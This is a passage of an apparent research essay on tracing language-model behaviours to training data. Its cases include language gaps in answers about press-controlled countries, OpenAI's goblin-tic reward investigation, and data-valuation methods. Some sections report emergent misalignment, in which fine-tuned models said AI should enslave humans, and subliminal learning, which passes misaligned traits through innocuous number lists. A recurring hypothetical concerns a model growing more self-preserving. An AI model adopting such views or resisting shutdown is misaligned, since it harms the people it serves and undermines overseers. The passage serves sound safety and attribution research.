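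The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between the two languages, and in some cases the national-language answers were less favourable.

This result is correlational, and countries with a controlled press also tend to differ from others in wealth, political culture and the amount of text they publish online. The number of questions doesn't solve this, because there are only 37 countries, with only ten in the two lowest categories of press freedom.

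Some alternative explanations fit the data poorly. A shortage of online text can hardly be the whole explanation, because Estonian also has few speakers and Estonia is in the group with the freest press. The models are also probably not just more positive in the languages of less free countries, because their answers about the United States and China generally did not follow the same pattern, although answers in those languages did somewhat favour China. Results were similar when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

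The pattern was also much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially in the Claude models. The researchers suggest that these models avoid judging political figures. If so, post-training can hide an effect of the training data, and an audit limited to questions about leaders might have missed it.

A smaller study of vaccination schedules supports the idea that a country's own documents influence answers in its language. The team asked models, in 56 languages, at what age children should receive particular doses. Whatever the language, the models most often gave the schedule used in the United States. When a country's schedule for a dose differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national schedule an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers live in that country, and almost 17% if 98% do.

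Health ministries publish these schedules without suppressing rival versions, so the result concerns the influence of institutions in general rather than censorship. A simpler possible explanation is that the model adapts its answers to its likely readers. A question in Finnish about when to vaccinate a child probably comes from someone in Finland, so a helpful model should give the Finnish schedule. A model might adapt its political answers in the same way, even if state media makes up little of its training data.

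### What else could explain the language gap

People may write more favourably about China in Chinese than in English even when the government hasn't scripted what they write. The third study suggests that this explains part of the gap, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the open model's answers more favourable. But state censors had already removed some criticism from those pages, and authors may have censored themselves. No available corpus shows what people in China would have written with a free press, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the effect of state control from that of national opinion.

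Post-training could also create a gap between languages. If a developer post-trains mostly in English, the model's English answers would follow the developer's wishes closely, while its Chinese answers would stay nearer to the pretraining text. Both the Chinese text and the uneven post-training would then be causes of the gap, and changing either one would narrow it. The third study provides some evidence for this, since translating the instruction examples into Chinese reduced the effect of the added news articles.

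A stronger version of this objection is that the developer's Chinese-speaking raters preferred favourable answers about China. The near-50% average for other countries doesn't rule this out, because the raters might have cared only about China. Outsiders can't test this directly, but the developer could put the same questions to the last checkpoint before post-training, with a few examples to show it how to answer. If the gap is already present there, the raters didn't create it.

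Models made in China raise a different difficulty because Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more favourable answers about China for 99% of their questions, in both languages. Either training data or regulation could explain this result. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its choice of data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that outsiders can't easily separate these factors. The main audits avoid much of this problem because they used models from American companies.

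The researchers argue that state media control is the best explanation for the results of all six studies, though they do not claim that any one study proves it. It seems reasonable to conclude that state media contribute to the gap, since the researchers have shown that the text is available, that models reproduce parts of it, and that training on it moves answers in the expected direction. The studies provide little evidence of how much of the gap comes from state media. Measuring that would require retraining a multilingual model with the 3.1 million matched documents replaced by other Chinese pages on the same topics, followed by the same post-training. Even that would measure only the effect of the text the state added, not the text it suppressed.

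The published audits used models that their developers have since replaced. According to Good Authority, the researchers repeated their analyses with newer models and the findings held, including the relationship with press freedom, which GPT-5.5 showed in a set of 38 countries. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to a few old models. The repeated analyses don't separate the possible causes, though, because the new models may share both the training data and the post-training practices of the old ones.

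### OpenAI's goblin investigation

A developer can look for causes that don't appear in any public corpus. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few odd metaphors asked the team to add "goblin" and "gremlin" to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

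Those figures alone are weak evidence of a problem in training. The team checked these words because someone had already noticed them, and among thousands of words a few will always become more common from one model to the next. But the rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was also a clue.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. A response with the Nerdy personality therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response:

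$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI argues, plausibly, that a general trend on the internet would have spread more evenly, but the figure alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy personality came with a system prompt that asked for playful language, and people who choose it may ask more often about fantasy games. Either could increase mentions of goblins even if training had never encouraged them.

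The next step required access that only the developer has. The team used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out among the rewards that scored these answers. It gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets the team examined.

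Comparing answers to the same task removes the influence of the topic, but the answers could still differ in other ways. Perhaps the reward favoured playful writing in general, and playful answers mentioned goblins more often. The team could test this by replacing "goblin" with another word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again. Even if the reward favoured playfulness rather than the word itself, it could still have made the habit grow. Reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring answer more likely as a whole, so it can strengthen a word that merely accompanies the quality being rewarded.

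### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, the team counted creature words at different points in training, with and without it. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Suppose that the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. Both rates tripled, so comparing their growth would show no effect of the reward. OpenAI instead concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other, which would be spillover.

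However, anything else that encouraged creature words everywhere, such as another reward or a change in the training data, should also produce equal growth. The audit makes the Nerdy reward a much more plausible cause than an unknown factor, but the growth curves can't distinguish between the two.

The habit may also have spread through the training data. Developers often use model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. The team searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". They also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

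OpenAI describes the likely result as a feedback loop. A reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the model writes more such answers, and some of these become training examples that reinforce the habit. An investigator who looked only at the last stage would find many fine-tuning examples that mention goblins and could blame them for the behaviour. Those examples may well have contributed, but they may have been there because of an earlier reward.

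### What the release dates add

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in that model's responses fell. Because the model was already trained, the drop shows how much the prompt and the users who chose it had contributed to the count, and can't be explained by the reward or the fine-tuning data. If the affected users then received answers like everyone else's, mentions of goblins should have fallen by about two thirds.

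GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, so that personality's prompt can't be the only cause. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the reward, which is consistent with the habit coming from training.

The dates can't show which part of training was responsible. GPT-5.5 was a new model and may have differed from GPT-5.4 in its pretraining data, rewards and fine-tuning examples. A comparison of releases combines all of these differences, as does a comparison of models with different cutoff dates. The timing is useful mainly because it rules out the prompt as a complete explanation, which one might otherwise infer from the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses.

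OpenAI then removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words from its training data. It also added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to suppress the habit, which employees had noticed during testing. OpenAI reports no results from a model trained after the reward and data changes. A drop in creature words in a later model would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show which change had worked, because OpenAI made both together.

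### The missing training run

OpenAI also does not report retraining the model with only the reward removed. It could do this without training a whole new model, by returning to a checkpoint from before the reward was used and repeating the later training without it, keeping the tasks and other rewards the same. Nadkarni and colleagues used this approach for short stretches of pretraining. If goblins stayed rare in answers both with and without the Nerdy prompt, the reward would be a cause of both the habit and its spread.

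To measure the role of the fine-tuning examples as well, the team would need four versions of the model:

| | Examples with creature words kept | Examples with creature words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | Original training | Effect of replacing the examples |
| **Nerdy reward removed** | Effect of removing the reward | Effect of both changes |

Suppose 3% of answers mention goblins after the original training, 2% without the reward, 2% with the examples replaced, and 0.1% with both changes. Removing either cause alone would lower the rate by one percentage point, but removing both would lower it by 2.9. The separate effects add up to only two points, almost a third less than the combined effect, because each cause can partly sustain the habit without the other.

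The table still understates the reward's effect if some of the examples exist only because of the reward. To measure the total effect, the company would have to train the earlier model without it, have that model write new examples, and train the next model on those. This takes more compute, but it answers what people usually mean when they ask where the goblins came from.

Even without these runs, the case that the reward contributed to the habit is strong. The audit compared answers to the same tasks, the reward applied to the personality in which the habit was most common, and OpenAI has plausibly explained how the habit spread further. How much the reward contributed is much less certain, especially in GPT-5.5, where the fine-tuning examples could have kept the habit going.

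Outsiders could have discovered some of this by counting goblins in answers from successive models, or by asking the same questions with and without the Nerdy personality. They could not have found the reward, and if they had searched public corpora, they might have blamed all the fantasy fiction they found. They also cannot check OpenAI's percentages, because the company published neither the answers nor the reward scores behind them. Waight and colleagues released their code and much of their data, so others can check their calculations, but nobody outside the companies can check what the commercial models trained on.

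In the invented case of the shutdown stories, an outsider would probably start with the stories, since they are public and resemble the behaviour. The goblin investigation suggests that the developer should also examine the rewards. If a reward for frank or consistent answers scored self-preserving replies higher than compliant ones on the same prompts, the rate could rise from 10% to 30% without any new stories in the corpus. Testing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether most of the rise occurred during that stage. If it did, the reward would be a plausible cause, but the stories could still have made the model more likely to produce the replies that the reward then strengthened. Repeating the stage without the reward, on models trained with and without the stories, would separate the effects of the reward and the stories.

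## Behaviours that have no single or visible source

A behaviour need not come from a single, recognisable text, though people who ask which text caused it usually assume that it does. Several texts may each be enough to cause the behaviour, thousands may each contribute a little, the cause may look nothing like the behaviour, or the behaviour may depend on the random seed. More compute and the right hypothesis would solve some of these problems. Others would remain even with unlimited retraining, because the question of which text caused the behaviour has no single answer.

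### Two documents that each suffice

Suppose two web pages state the same obscure fact, and training on either one is enough for a model to answer a question about it. The obvious test is leave-one-out, which removes one document, retrains the model and measures the change. Let $v$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of page A is then

$$v(A, B) - v(B) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

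Suppose pages A and B both contain the answer to a question. Removing either page alone leaves the model able to answer, so each gets zero credit, yet the model can't answer if both are missing. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem for two copyright owners with nearly identical data, who would both seem to have contributed almost nothing.

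The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a document's contribution over every order in which one could add the documents. If A comes before B, it raises $v$ from 0 to 1. If it comes after B, it adds nothing. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and B gets the other half. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, show that this extends to larger groups. If any one of $m$ interchangeable documents is enough, leave-one-out gives each of them zero and the Shapley value gives each $1/m$. Fifty articles reporting the same election result would therefore get 2% each.

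According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), the Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies a set of four axioms. One of these requires that documents that contribute equally get equal shares of the credit, which is a problem if one of them is a copy. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who merely duplicates a dataset would get half the credit for it. If the calculation treated every file separately, someone who made nine copies would get 90%.

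A Shapley value also can't predict what would happen if a document were removed. The two pages above differ from two pages that the model needs together, such as one that names a person's employer and another that gives the employer's address.

| | $v$ with one page | $v$ with both pages | Leave-one-out value of each page | Shapley value of each page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
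| The model needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Both rows have the same Shapley values, but removing one page changes nothing in the first row and ends the behaviour in the second.

When either of two pages is enough to produce a behaviour, no amount of retraining could show, even in principle, which one caused it. The effect of removing both pages is well defined, but measuring it is impractical because there are too many combinations to test. Half a billion documents form about $1.25 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, and redundant groups are often much larger than two.

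### Group effects that single scores miss

Researchers usually estimate the influence of a group of training examples by adding up the examples' individual scores. This lets them compute each score once and reuse it for any group, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the sum ignores interactions between examples.

Leave-one-out scores can make the most isolated examples look the most important. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows this with a small artificial dataset where every point but one has close neighbours. Only the isolated point gets a nonzero score, because a neighbour can replace any of the others.

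Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction to the ordinary influence function. Let $u_i$ be the inverse Hessian multiplied by the gradient of the loss on text $i$, which is proportional to the estimated change in the parameters when text $i$ is removed. Let $u_S$ be the sum of these over a group $S$, and $H_f$ the curvature of the behaviour $f$. The estimated effect of removing the group is

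$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S$$

The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a contribution from every pair of texts, and that contribution is typically positive if the two texts move the parameters in similar directions.

Suppose $f$ is the loss on a test question, and removing one document raises it by 0.010 through the first term and 0.001 through the second. If ten identical documents are removed, the first term grows tenfold to 0.10, and the second grows a hundredfold, also to 0.10. The estimated effect of removing all ten is 0.20, while adding up the ten separate estimates would give 0.11.

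Heo and colleagues tested this by retraining small classifiers and regression models without groups of similar examples. Their estimates ranked the groups more accurately than ordinary influence functions did in all six settings, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.67. They also selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for training Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of seven tasks. The average result was 57.3 when they selected by ordinary influence scores, 63.0 when they selected at random and 66.9 when they used the correction. Ordinary scores did worse than random selection, probably because many of the examples with the highest individual scores were redundant.

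The language-model experiment tested which data to train on, not which data had caused an existing behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence for attribution. The correction also can't fit sudden changes, because it has only a linear and a quadratic term. It would fail, for example, if removing 49 of the 50 election articles changed nothing and removing the last one erased the fact.

A list of the highest-scoring documents can miss whole groups of causes for the same reason. Suppose a behaviour has ten sources, each represented by many interchangeable documents with equal scores. A top-ten list is then effectively a random draw, and Bai and Zhi's formula says that it will cover about 6.5 of the ten sources on average:

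$$10\,\big(1 - 0.9^{10}\big) \approx 6.5$$

In one test, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 of ten groups, while a method that accounted for the examples it had already chosen covered 9.7.

### Learning a pattern from related ones

A model can also learn something that no training text directly demonstrates. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article comes before a plural noun. They found 2,448 sentences with this construction in a corpus of 100 million tokens, then trained small models with and without those sentences. They used three seeds for each version and repeated other text to keep the number of tokens the same.

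In the test, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%. Models trained after the researchers removed every example of the construction they could find still scored 47%, which preserved almost two thirds of the advantage over guessing.

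The researchers may have missed a few examples, but these are unlikely to explain the result. When they added 300 examples of an ungrammatical word order to the corpus, the models judged that order about as well as before. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0%, so statistics on very short word sequences can't explain the result either.

To find out what the models had learned from, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look most like the missing construction, made almost no difference. Removing phrases that treat a plural measurement as singular, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", had a much larger effect, as did making adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" or "an". Removing a random set of sentences as large as the largest of these sets had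 less effect.

These related constructions mattered much less when the corpus also contained direct examples. The two kinds of evidence are partly redundant, so an experiment that removed only one would underestimate how much the model learned from it.

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, came to a less optimistic conclusion. They added invented words to a corpus of 16 million words and tested whether a small model learned how to use them. For example, the model had to work out that a word referred to a woman, and therefore prefer "has devoted herself" to "has devoted himself" after it. They compared three kinds of evidence, with up to 100 exposures:

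1. the correct test sentence itself
2. a sentence with the same structure but other words, such as one ending in "is painting herself"
3. a sentence with a different structure, such as one ending in "judges her work"

The test sentence itself generally helped. Sentences with the same structure helped in only four of seven areas of grammar, and sentences with a different structure mostly did not help. For verbs that need an object, more of these sentences made the model worse. The model seems to have learned what usually came directly after the invented word instead of how the sentence worked.

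The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Misra and Mahowald tested a pattern made of familiar words, for which the corpus contained tens of thousands of related phrases. Oba and colleagues tested words the model had seen at most 100 times, written in a form that gave no hint of their grammar. When they instead used realistic made-up words with normal plural endings, the model was right 81% to 91% of the time on three areas of grammar before it had seen any of those words. It had presumably learned about plural endings from other words, which is also indirect evidence.

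*Under the Influence* questions whether results like Misra and Mahowald's reflect real generalisation or leftover associations between nearby words. Its experiments deliberately used patterns that seemed to depend on particular sentences, but influence methods recovered even those patterns unevenly and recovered facts poorly.

Tracing a construction to a family of related sentences is difficult mostly for practical reasons. Researchers can remove a family from the training data and measure the effect, but they first have to guess which family matters, and the most similar one may be the wrong guess. However, if thousands of sentences each contributed a little, looking for the single sentence that taught the construction is a mistake in principle.

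### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, a small, known dataset causes behaviour that doesn't resemble the data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Tice and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with bad advice.

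Two control datasets help identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it, not just on the code being insecure.

A search by content would almost certainly miss this cause. Someone asking why the model talked about enslaving humans would look for texts about AI and power, but the coding examples share hardly any words or topics with what it said. Even a search for insecure code would not distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless classroom version. Researchers can easily find the cause by experiment, fine-tuning the same model on each dataset and asking the same questions.

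Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though its strength varies. In the original study, it was much weaker in an open model with 32 billion parameters than in GPT-4o. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

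The fine-tuning examples may be only part of the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after such fine-tuning and controlled much of the misaligned behaviour. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and the fine-tuning made it do so more often. Both sets of text would then be necessary, as in the second row of the table above. In the same study, fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's alignment.

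Once developers suspect a fine-tuning dataset, they can test it with far less compute than repeating pretraining would take. Finding which pretraining texts made the model susceptible is much harder, and nobody has yet done it by retraining a large model without those texts.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could at least see that something was wrong with the training examples. Subliminal learning removes even that clue. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describe the following experiment:

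1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains something else.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

With GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. In another experiment, the teacher was a model with emergent misalignment, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control models.

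The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably don't contain a coded message that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters $w_0$, and a small change $\Delta$ gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let the matrix $J$ describe how the output changes with the parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

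$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. If the student started from different parameters, it would have a different $J$ and the argument would no longer hold. The proof covers only a small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer in a full training run.

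Later work suggests the effect is real but fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it mostly to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. The experiments also fine-tuned students on the output of a single teacher, whereas developers normally mix data from many sources.

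A content search fails here for a more basic reason than it does with insecure code. The same numbers can change one model and leave another unaffected, so their effect doesn't depend on the text alone. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not reliably detect the trait by reading the data, but comparing a student trained on these numbers with one trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers reveals the effect. It would therefore help to record which model wrote each synthetic training example. In the invented case of the shutdown stories, the new model could have become more self-preserving by training on mathematics solutions from a self-preserving predecessor, even if no solution mentioned shutdown.

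### When the random seed decides

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that behave differently. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which runs near the point where an ability emerges fall into distinct clusters of behaviour. If one run in five produces a self-preserving model, the corpus may explain that rate, but not why a particular run produced such a model.

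Chance also makes the effects of single texts very hard to measure. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, detecting an effect of size $\delta$ with 80% power requires approximately

$$16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs with the text and as many without it. If the rate of self-preserving answers varies by 3 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 3-point effect takes 16 runs of each kind. Detecting an effect of 0.01 points takes 1.44 million. Using the same seeds in both groups can reduce these numbers, but the cost remains high. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 examples, in a training set of only 1,024 short texts.

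Earlier researchers took poor agreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining as a sign that the influence estimates were wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue instead that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy". They treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of outcomes, so they define a text's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference could be a change in the mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

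Suppose every training run that includes a certain text produces a model that gives self-preserving answers 20% of the time. Without the text, half the runs produce a rate of 0% and the other half 40%. The mean is 20% either way, so an average over runs would show no effect. But a developer would want to know about the text, because removing it raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20 points. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also 20 points.

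Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate these distributions without retraining. They train several models on the full data, calculate how removing the text would change each one, and use the adjusted models as an approximate sample of what retraining would produce. In a test on handwritten digits, they used this method to find examples whose removal would make a model's outputs vary less between runs. Retraining confirmed the prediction, and these were not the examples with the largest effect on the mean. All their experiments used small networks, and the method needs several complete training runs, which few developers could afford for a large language model.

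Fixing the seed removes this noise, but the resulting answer may not mean much. Bae and colleagues warn that the effect of removing an example from a single run can be noisy and idiosyncratic. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, replacing a single row of one batch substantially changed the final parameters. Removing a soup recipe from the corpus could therefore turn a self-preserving model into a compliant one simply by changing the course of training. The recipe would be a cause in the strict sense that the behaviour would not have occurred without it, but removing almost any other text might have had the same effect. More compute would not remove this obstacle, because it would only confirm that the recipe made a difference in that run. To learn whether the recipe's content mattered, researchers have to compare many runs with it and many without it.
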